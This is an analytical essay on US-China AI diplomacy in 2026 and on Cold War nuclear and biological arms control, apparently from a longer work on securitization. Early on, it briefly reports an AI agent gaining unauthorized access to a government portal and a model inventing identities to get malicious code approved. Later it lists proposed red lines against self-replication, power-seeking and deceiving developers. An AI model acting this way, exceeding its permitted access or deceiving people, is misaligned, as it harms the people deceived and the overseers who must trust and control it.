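Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China Daily, citing the Chinese Foreign Ministry, reports that he and Xi held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Biden and Xi had agreed to roughly the same thing at Woodside two and a half years earlier. The two governments held the first session four months after Trump's visit.

In the meantime, several AI systems had misbehaved, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes two cases. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and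 SpaceX called for stricter regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

Both governments at first suspected a trick. Trump called the fear of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. The two accusations can't both be right, but they are good evidence that each government thought the shared-risk framing might be used against it, and that a warning from a company in one country does not easily persuade officials in the other.

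The new dialogue opened on September 20 at a trade meeting in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence, after the economic issues. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer represented the United States. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue "under the bilateral economic and trade consultation mechanism".

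### Washington: two versions of one agreement

Xi began a state visit to Washington three days later. At the White House on September 24, he told Trump that their countries were both AI powers and that they competed but had more reason to cooperate. He said each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. According to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should continue their dialogue. If this account is accurate, Trump used the shared-risk framing with Xi ten days after publicly calling the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

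The White House then published a list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight Chinese items, between drug enforcement and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta.

| Point | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
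|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
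| Terminology | Both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The wording is so similar that officials from both sides must have negotiated it. Both governments mention risks and benefits in the same phrase, which lets Beijing discuss development and Washington discuss its industry. Neither list names an enemy, mentions chips in connection with the dialogue, or specifies what the dialogue should produce.

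The United States and China disagree about what to call AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". When journalists asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China "respects their choice of the term" (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The spokesperson added that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus". This was a polite denial, because it implied that they had not yet agreed.

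The name matters a little for the agreement itself, because a Chinese official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could read "super intelligence" in the researchers' narrower sense and argue that one involving an ordinary chatbot was not an "SI incident". More importantly, the White House declared that both presidents had agreed to something that Beijing would not confirm, which is a reason for caution about other agreements that only American officials have described.

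Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi also said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xi had proposed this at the White House meeting. Neither the White House's paragraph on AI nor the Foreign Ministry's list of eight results includes this agreement, so it may be Wang's summary of a friendly conversation.

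### An incident channel with no agreed incidents

The channel is the most practical result of the talks. Some have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on it in the meetings before the summit, but it remained unclear which incidents would qualify and what the two sides would have to tell each other.

The definition determines whether the channel would have covered the accidents of summer 2026. The OpenAI agent broke into an Australian website, so no Chinese system was affected. The United States would have had nothing to report if the channel is only for incidents that affect the other country. But if it is also for failures that could recur elsewhere, Beijing would have had good reason to want the details, since Chinese companies build similar agents.

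A government will tend to report an incident when the harm it expects to avoid is larger than the cost of reporting. Let *m* be the chance that the other side would mistake the incident for an attack, *H* the harm that would follow, and *C* the cost of admitting a failure and perhaps revealing a secret ability. The government reports if

*m* × *H* > *C*.

If *H* is 100 and *C* is 5, it reports only when *m* is above 5%. A runaway program that attacks a Chinese power company would easily meet that threshold, but a model that nearly escaped from a California laboratory would not, because nobody in Beijing would have noticed it. Yet a report of the near-escape could teach the other side more, as reports of near misses do in aviation.

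Officials could lower *C* by agreeing in advance on a list of incidents that each side must report. Reports would then be routine, and failing to report an incident would look worse than admitting it. They could also start with incidents that are already public, since reporting those reveals little. Either step would make the channel useful outside emergencies, though a channel used only for emergencies is still worth having.

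The two governments also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which China's Foreign Ministry wants to conclude "as soon as possible". They have not said how it would relate to the AI channel. Officials would need to know in advance which channel to use if, for example, an AI system disabled a military satellite.

### Shenzhen: what was written and what was said

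Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal. It uses "agreed" only for an action plan on the general relationship, and it attributes no remark about AI to Trump.

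Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

The most striking claim came from Bessent, who told the television channel CNBC the next day that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length, and he described the agreement in three ways:

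- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These commitments are quite different. The first would rule out a drone that picks its own target and perhaps a missile defence system that fires faster than a person can react. The third would allow both, as long as a human had ordered the operation they were part of. The third version would change almost nothing, because hardly any government plans to let a machine start a war by itself. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that both governments promised at Lima, because someone who approves a machine's choices without time to examine them is still involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*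 that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent may have reported a conversation accurately. Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough that an American could take it to include weapons, and China has reason to keep such an understanding vague while its armed forces develop AI. But after the disagreement about "super intelligence", an American account without Chinese confirmation doesn't establish a commitment.

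It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions it, although both would have been natural places to announce it. Officials could count the presidents' own discussion of AI that month as the promised exchange, but a few sentences between two leaders are a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists.

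| Commitment | Who has stated it | In what form |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | Written, in separate accounts of the meeting |
| A dialogue on risks and benefits (September 2026) | Both governments | Written, in nearly identical words |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments | Written, with no definition of an incident |
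| Use of the term "super intelligence" (September 2026) | United States | Written; China did not confirm it |
| Joint prevention of misuse (September 2026) | China | Reported by Wang Yi |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November 2026) | United States | Reported by Bessent |
| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | United States | Trump's remark, without details |
| AI always under human control (November 2026) | China | Written, as Xi's proposal |

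None of these is a treaty, and none includes inspections or a penalty for breaking it.

### Criminals as the common enemy

In 2026 the two governments focused on non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, who might get hold of powerful AI. This is politically convenient because, like the pirates in Buzan and Wæver's example, these groups let both governments talk about threats without accusing each other. Earlier, in Geneva, the Americans had complained of misuse "including by the PRC", which cast China as a threat.

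Both governments also have an interest in stopping criminals from using AI. A gang that used it to break into hospital networks could attack hospitals in either country. The two countries' police forces already work together, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's September list includes several joint drug cases with dozens of arrests.

But it is often hard to tell whether a hacker works for a state. American officials have long accused Beijing of using private contractors for espionage. In the interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could hear his remark as an accusation against China's companies, if not its government.

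China would also have to give up more than the United States to keep models away from non-state actors. Its leading developers release many models openly, so anyone can download and alter them, and Chinese officials present this as a gift to poorer countries. A rule against giving dangerous models to unknown users would disrupt that policy. It would fit the existing practice of the leading American companies, which mostly sell access to models they keep on their own computers and can cut off customers they distrust. If the talks reach specific measures, such a rule is likely to cause one of the first disputes.

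The focus on outsiders also leaves out the accidents that caused so much alarm in 2026. OpenAI had failed to control the agent that entered the Australian portal, and no criminal had directed it. Such a case could count as an "incident", the word both governments chose for the channel, but not as "misuse".

### Does an American lead make the talks possible?

Bessent has claimed that the United States and China can talk about AI because the United States is ahead. The claim has some merit. A government that feels secure in its lead can discuss safeguards without suspecting that every proposal is meant to slow it down. A rival that is behind has a reason to join the talks, since it may learn something and would gain from any restraint by the leader.

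However, the claim does not explain why these talks started and stopped, because the United States was ahead throughout. It led in 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed to talk, in 2025, when no talks took place, and in 2026, when the talks resumed. Its lead was also probably larger at the time of the Geneva talks than in 2026, judging by the test scores that Abiri cites.

The talks may instead have become more serious as the lead shrank, because Washington could no longer assume that a dangerous model would be American. Berkowitz comes close to this argument in observing that the September agreement acknowledges both countries as serious competitors. The dates fit this explanation better, but they can't show which explanation is right because so much else changed in 2026.

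The effect of a lead probably also depends on what the two sides discuss. A lead matters little for a hotline, which both can use equally, but much more for a limit on computing power.

Bessent's claim may make more sense as an argument to an American audience. An official who negotiates with a rival has to show people at home that negotiating isn't weakness, and many in Congress regard any AI agreement with China as a concession. If talks are a product of American strength, people who want to win the race can support them too. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against Chinese models, and that competition had "nothing to do" with the understanding on military AI. Securitization theorists would recognize this as an attempt to take military AI out of the rivalry while leaving the rest of the issue in it.

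This argument has a drawback, because Chinese officials can hear it too. If US officials say they are talking because the United States is ahead, Chinese officials may conclude that China would be treated better if it caught up, or that the United States would leave the talks once it fell behind.

### Inside the trade talks

Security officials and diplomats conducted the AI dialogue at Geneva in 2024. By September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary and a Chinese vice premier responsible for the economy had taken it over, and they discussed AI along with tariffs. All three presidential meetings in 2026 also covered both AI and trade. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) describes a September summit that covered the AI channel, $30 billion in tariff cuts, rare earths, coal, fentanyl and tolls in the Strait of Hormuz.

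People who want AI risk kept apart from trade worry that one side will suspend safety talks to put pressure on the other. China has done this with talks on other issues. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and several military contacts after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island. The AI dialogue is at least as vulnerable to suspension. In September 2026 the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, from November 10 to about January 10, 2027. If it lapses, the officials responsible for AI would also be the ones raising tariffs on each other's goods.

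In a trade negotiation, each side gives something only in return for something else. An official used to this may treat a warning about a dangerous model as a concession to save for the right moment, even though the warning is useful only if sent at once. The Treasury also has far more experience with tariffs and sanctions than with testing AI models, so technical questions may get little attention.

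One argument for linking AI to trade is that presidents attend trade summits. Trump has shown little interest in AI safety for its own sake but has met Xi three times in seven months, with a fourth meeting planned for mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Each meeting makes officials look for something to announce. The separate Geneva dialogue had clearer expertise but no deadline, and it met once. Linkage also allows exchanges that a separate dialogue could not. For example, Beijing might accept inspections of its data centers in return for chips, but would be unlikely to accept them in return for inspections of American data centers alone.

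The record so far mildly favors linkage. Washington announced new limits on renting chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still asked for more coordination on AI safety. Beijing protested against the rule but did not publicly threaten the dialogue or the channel. But this was a single test at a time when both presidents wanted the truce to hold, and a Taiwan crisis would be a much harder one.

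The two views can be partly reconciled, because a summit can create an institution that then works without summits. Presidents could use a trade meeting to approve the channel and then give it to technical staff with their own budget and timetable. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September results suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The AI channel will not meet that description until officials other than Bessent and He run it.

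### Scientists and unofficial talks

Scientists and former officials have met more often than the governments have, and have made more specific proposals. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Its leading participants include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five "red lines": no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive its developers. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai dealt with emergency preparations and with systems that might escape human control.

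Companies have taken part in similar meetings. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have also discussed military AI with each other since 2019, well before the governments did.

Nobody in such talks has to defend a government's position, so a scientist can more easily describe loss of control as a danger to everyone without seeming to accept blame or to ask for chips. Scientists also risk less by framing AI as a shared danger, because they don't control armed forces and can't be held to a promise. Their red lines have been public since 2024, yet the governments' texts of September 2026 still refer only to "risks". Scientists in China have less freedom to contradict their government, so agreement at these talks may overstate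 how much Beijing accepts.

Joint research is a third kind of contact, and for a long time it was the largest. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the United States and China wrote more AI papers together than any other pair of countries, and about four times as many in 2021 as in 2010. But the number grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual rate since 2010. When the two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and American officials stressed that the agreement would not help develop critical technologies such as AI.

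Supporters of joint work on AI safety argue that a method for detecting deceptive models is useful to everyone, and that Americans benefit even when it is used in Shanghai. But safety research can also improve products. Training with human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow people's intentions, helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Officials who see AI as a race would want to review each joint project for such benefits, and after a few reviews many researchers will choose an easier partner.

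Some subjects carry less of this risk. American and Chinese scientists could compare how models behave in tests for dangerous capabilities without sharing how to train them, or study accidents that are already public. They could also draft the list of reportable incidents that the official channel lacks. The five red lines would be a reasonable first version because they cover events such as a model copying itself to outside computers without permission, which is an incident under any sensible definition.

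## Nuclear and biological weapons: agreements between hostile states

The United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements about nuclear and biological weapons while each still regarded the other as a mortal enemy. Their first negotiation, over international control of atomic energy, opened with warnings about the survival of humanity, but it failed and was followed by an arms race. Most of the later agreements had more modest aims, and self-interest explains them better than concern for humanity does.

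### The plan to take atomic energy out of national hands

Before the first atomic bomb was built, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr expected a nuclear arms race. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate joint control. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

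The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made Bohr's idea respectable. That December, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegation put the subject last on a long agenda and insisted that on security matters the commission answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

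To prepare an American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which turned to consultants led by David Lilienthal. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the most influential consultant. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished in March 1946, the consultants recalled that they had first looked for a system of inspection and then abandoned it. They thought that a bare promise not to build bombs was unrealistic and that inspectors could not reliably police an atomic industry under national control.

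They instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would mine the uranium, run the dangerous plants and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments could run safer reactors under licence. Cheating would be much easier to recognize under this plan. Any national uranium mine would be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not have to work out what the uranium was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, other governments would have a clear warning and plants on their own territory with which to respond.

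The consultants also had to persuade Americans who wanted to keep their lead. They promised that if the plan broke down before it was complete, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", because *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* kept bomb-making facilities in the country throughout the transition. So even the most internationalist of the official plans protected the United States if cooperation failed, and Soviet readers could see that too.

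### Baruch and Gromyko

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations on June 14, 1946. "We must elect World Peace or World Destruction," Baruch said in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946). This was a clear attempt at macrosecuritization, since it presented humanity as under threat. But he also said that a country would need "a guarantee of safety" before it gave up any "winning weapons". The two statements are compatible, but the second meant that the United States had to be assured of its own safety before it would act to protect humanity.

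Baruch's best-known change was to demand swift penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The consultants had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch gave private companies a larger role in mining. They also criticize the plan to begin with a survey of uranium, because the United States could have learned the Soviet Union's secrets and then withdrawn. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace made the same complaint at the time. He argued that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue.

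Baruch does not deserve all the blame for this, because the consultants had already written that control of raw materials was "the first job that the Authority must undertake". A more tactful negotiator would still have presented the same imbalance.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). The three plans differed as follows.

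| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | An international authority owns and runs them, including mines | The authority owns or manages them, with more room for private mining | A ban on atomic weapons; governments keep their own industries |
| American bombs | Given up in stages | Given up after effective controls and punishments exist | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
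| Punishment | Not specified | Swift, and free of the veto | Under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Abolished for atomic violations | Kept |

The history *The Manhattan Project* describes the quarrel as being over which step should come first. The Americans wanted agreement on controls before they reduced their arsenal, while the Soviets wanted a ban before they would negotiate meaningfully about anything else. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check whether Stalin was building any.

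By August Gromyko was complaining that no country had the right to say "either accept our plan or we will refuse to conclude the convention", as the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported. He also said that nobody doubted the need for some kind of control. In November Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own files. The proposal was a response to American criticism that the Soviet position did not address inspection. It was probably little more than that, since Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

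The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals on December 31, 1946, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the plan because the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Why national survival won

Baruch publicly made what securitization theory calls a securitizing move, but the people who could act on it did not accept it. Stalin had no interest in giving up the bomb, and Truman was half persuaded at most. Many of Truman's advisers expected the American monopoly to last for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. They thought the United States would win an arms race.

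It was also harder in 1946 than it is now to see the bomb as a threat to humanity, because that danger was still a forecast. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. It had rapidly sent its soldiers home after the war and wanted the bomb to deter the large Soviet army in Europe, which was already in Berlin.

*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of 1950, judged that the United States could use atomic bombs to strike "a serious blow" against the Soviet Union's capacity for war, but that this would probably not stop Soviet forces from occupying Western Europe. By then American officials were comparing what each side could do to the other, and international control of atomic weapons was no longer a serious option.

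The Soviets had reason to fear that the American plan would preserve the US nuclear lead, at least for a while. The Carnegie Endowment gives this as one of Stalin's motives. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a similar conclusion by Boudreaux and colleagues, who warn that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

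Better language would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe consider its failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The most important for later agreements is a conflict between transparency and security, which they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Suppose *a* is the least access to Soviet territory that would convince Washington that the Soviets were not cheating, and *b* is the most that Moscow could grant without exposing itself to attack. An agreement is possible only if

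*a* ≤ *b*.

In 1946 the United States wanted extensive access to Soviet territory, because a bomb program could be hidden anywhere in the largest country in the world, and the Soviet Union would tolerate almost none. Framing may affect both positions, since a government that regards its rival as a mortal enemy will demand more access and tolerate less. But framing cannot account for the whole gap, because even a fairly trusting American president would have wanted to know where the uranium was going.

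*Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that states will protect humanity from nuclear war only if they come to see doing so as part of their own national security. This is a sensible reading of 1946, when neither government saw it that way. But it weakens the case for speaking about humanity at all, since states would then be acting mainly out of national interest. Lewis-Jones would answer that the interests of states and humanity coincide, because a nuclear winter would destroy the states along with everyone else.

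### How the bomb became hard to give up

By the time governments understood the danger better, they had already built their defences around the bomb. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), by Matthew Rendall in the *European Journal of International Relations*, explains why they have kept it. Rendall builds on the work of Nathan Sears, who considered the attempt to control the bomb a failed macrosecuritisation.

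The Collingridge dilemma is part of the explanation. While a technology is new, governments can change course easily, but they disagree about how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, so many people and institutions depend on it that changing course is hard. The United States had more than 100 atomic bombs in 1949, and it and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 by 1959. By then, alliances, air bases and careers on both sides depended on these weapons.

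The other part concerns who bears the risk. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, though far worse if one comes. The living get most of that benefit and later generations get much of the risk, a point Rendall had already made about deterrence in an earlier article, *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. The chance of at least one such war within *n* years is then

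1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 4% over a four-year presidential term, 50% over 70 years and 95% over 300 years. A president could reasonably feel that the problem can wait, and so could each successor. Surveys fit this pattern. Many Americans and Russians have thought that a nuclear war might well kill them, but few named it among their country's biggest problems.

The argument depends on the yearly risk staying roughly constant, but governments can reduce it. If a hotline and better warning systems cut it from 1% to 0.1%, the chance over 70 years falls to about 7%. Rendall would reply, correctly, that any constant risk eventually adds up, but a few extra centuries would give people time to find something better than deterrence.

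Rendall thinks the same logic may apply to AI if the danger in any one year always seems small enough to accept. Lock-in could happen faster with AI than with the bomb because businesses everywhere already use AI, whereas atomic energy had hardly any customers outside the armed forces in the 1940s.

### After Cuba: the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for thirteen days. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, translate and decode. Near the end Khrushchev had his reply read out on Moscow radio because that was quicker than sending it through diplomatic channels.

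In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to install a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the chance of translation mistakes. Neither government had to trust the other or stop calling it a threat. Each feared that the other would start a war by mistake, and their fear of each other made the line more valuable. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were flying toward a damaged US ship, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack. The AI incident channel of 2026 is based on much the same idea.

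The hotline also needed no inspectors. A government gains little by cheating on an agreement to receive messages, and if it stops answering, the other side notices at once.

The test ban was more difficult. Since the 1950s, nuclear tests had scattered radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists were finding it in milk and children's teeth. In a speech that June, Kennedy reminded Americans of what they had in common with the Soviets, including that "we all breathe the same air". His appeal to shared risk, unlike Baruch's, referred to harm that was already happening and that neither side could keep out of its territory.

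Kennedy and Khrushchev first tried to ban all nuclear tests. They could not agree on inspections, which were needed because instruments of the time could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted at least seven. So in August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but still allowed underground tests. Each country could detect the banned explosions from outside the others' borders. In terms of the inequality above, *a* had fallen nearly to zero, and Moscow did not need to raise *b*.

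The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers continued testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. Kennedy also hoped the treaty would hinder China's effort to build a bomb, and his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out Khrushchev about that effort, without success. Washington and Moscow saw the treaty as a shared safety measure, but Beijing saw it as containment. China refused to sign, called the treaty a fraud meant to protect the superpowers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

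### The non-proliferation treaty

The superpowers' next major agreement was mainly about other countries. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Soviet Union, which Nazi Germany had invaded a generation earlier, worried most about West Germany. The United States worried that more nuclear states would reduce its influence and lead to more wars that might draw it in.

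An American plan for a nuclear-armed fleet with mixed crews from NATO countries held up the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it might have given West Germans some control over nuclear weapons. Once Washington dropped the plan, American and Soviet interests were close enough for the two countries to agree on a treaty. They opened it for signature in July 1968, while the United States was fighting North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

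Under the non-proliferation treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and received a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members without nuclear weapons do not divert material from power stations to bombs.

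According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Baruch plan. They argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other, so that both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. This fits the dates and explains why the two governments could agree in 1968 but not in 1946. But vulnerability alone was not enough. The Soviet Union could already do terrible damage to the United States by the early 1960s, and the argument over West Germany still held up the treaty for several years.

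Nuclear weapons spread less than Kennedy had expected. By the late 1980s fewer than ten states had built them, although India, Pakistan and Israel had stayed outside the treaty. American promises to defend countries such as Japan and West Germany helped, as did the treaty. The treaty did far less to restrain the superpowers, whose arsenals went on growing for almost two decades. Inspection also had limits. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a treaty member in good standing, had run a secret bomb program, partly at a site they had been visiting.

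### Biological weapons: a good treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and he asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. In public he warned of the weapons' "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and said that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

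The private reasons were more self-interested. Officials who reviewed the program found that germs were poor weapons because they worked slowly and depended on the weather. American nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack in any case. Germ weapons were also cheap, so if they became accepted, small states could more easily threaten a superpower that had paid for a much more expensive nuclear arsenal. Nixon also wanted to answer critics of American tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

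These were largely national-security reasons, and they led to one of the most complete acts of disarmament by any great power. The shared-risk language still gave other governments a reason to follow that did not depend on American military advantage. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in 1971 the Soviet Union, which had wanted the same treaty to ban chemical weapons, agreed to leave them out. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

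The Biological Weapons Convention included no inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon accepted this because he thought biological weapons were nearly useless. If the Soviets cheated, they would be wasting their money, and the United States would still have its nuclear weapons.

The Soviet leadership did not share that opinion. Soon after signing the convention, it expanded its biological weapons program through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program as a whole, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the scale of the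 program only became clear after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992.

Some Soviet officials apparently believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans had hidden their own program. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to show them otherwise, and Soviet cheating stayed hidden.

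Inspectors might not have solved the problem. A factory can grow dangerous bacteria in the tanks it uses to make vaccines, then clean them before a visit. The convention's members negotiated for years over an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. This is the same conflict between *a* and *b*, except that this time the United States wanted less access.

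The convention was still worth having because it turned a weapon that great powers had openly stockpiled into one that governments deny having. Having to deny a program makes it harder to run and makes defectors more likely. But the convention also shows how easily a treaty can rest on the assumption that both sides find a weapon useless when only one does.

### Ostpolitik and the Helsinki process

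The agreements described so far left the language of hostility mostly unchanged. Ostpolitik, West Germany's policy toward the communist East under Willy Brandt, was meant to change when governments used that language. Wæver's main example of desecuritization is Ostpolitik.

Until the late 1960s West Germany refused to recognize East Germany or to accept Poland's western border, which ran through land that had been German before 1945. Communist governments could therefore tell their people that the West wanted to take back territory, and treat travel, trade and foreign newspapers as threats to the state. Brandt, who became chancellor in 1969, signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970 that accepted the existing borders in practice, and another with East Germany in 1972. His adviser Egon Bahr called this approach "change through rapprochement".

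In Wæver's reading, the West made communist rulers more secure so that they would be less defensive. A ruler who no longer fears losing the country can let a few thousand pensioners visit their relatives. Over time, through such contacts, ordinary subjects stop being treated as security matters, and people can argue about them without challenging the survival of the state. Brandt gave the Eastern governments something they wanted, rather than asking them to trust him, and kept West Germany in NATO.

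The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 extended the bargain to 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Moscow got a promise that nobody would change Europe's borders by force, in exchange for promises to Western governments about human rights, family visits and the exchange of information. The signatories also agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion.

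Dissidents in Moscow, Prague and Warsaw soon quoted the human rights promises to their own governments, which arrested many of the dissidents. Desecuritization had limits, since the rulers relaxed about borders and visits but still treated organized criticism as a danger to the state.

Ostpolitik also did not stop the arms race. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads in 1970 to roughly 40,000 in 1986. In 1976 the Soviets began deploying the SS-20, a new missile that could hit any city in Western Europe, and NATO responded with new American missiles in 1983. Talks in Vienna on reducing troops in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989 without result. Brandt had changed how East and West Germans dealt with each other, but a West German chancellor had no control over the weapons that the Soviet Union and the United States aimed at one another.

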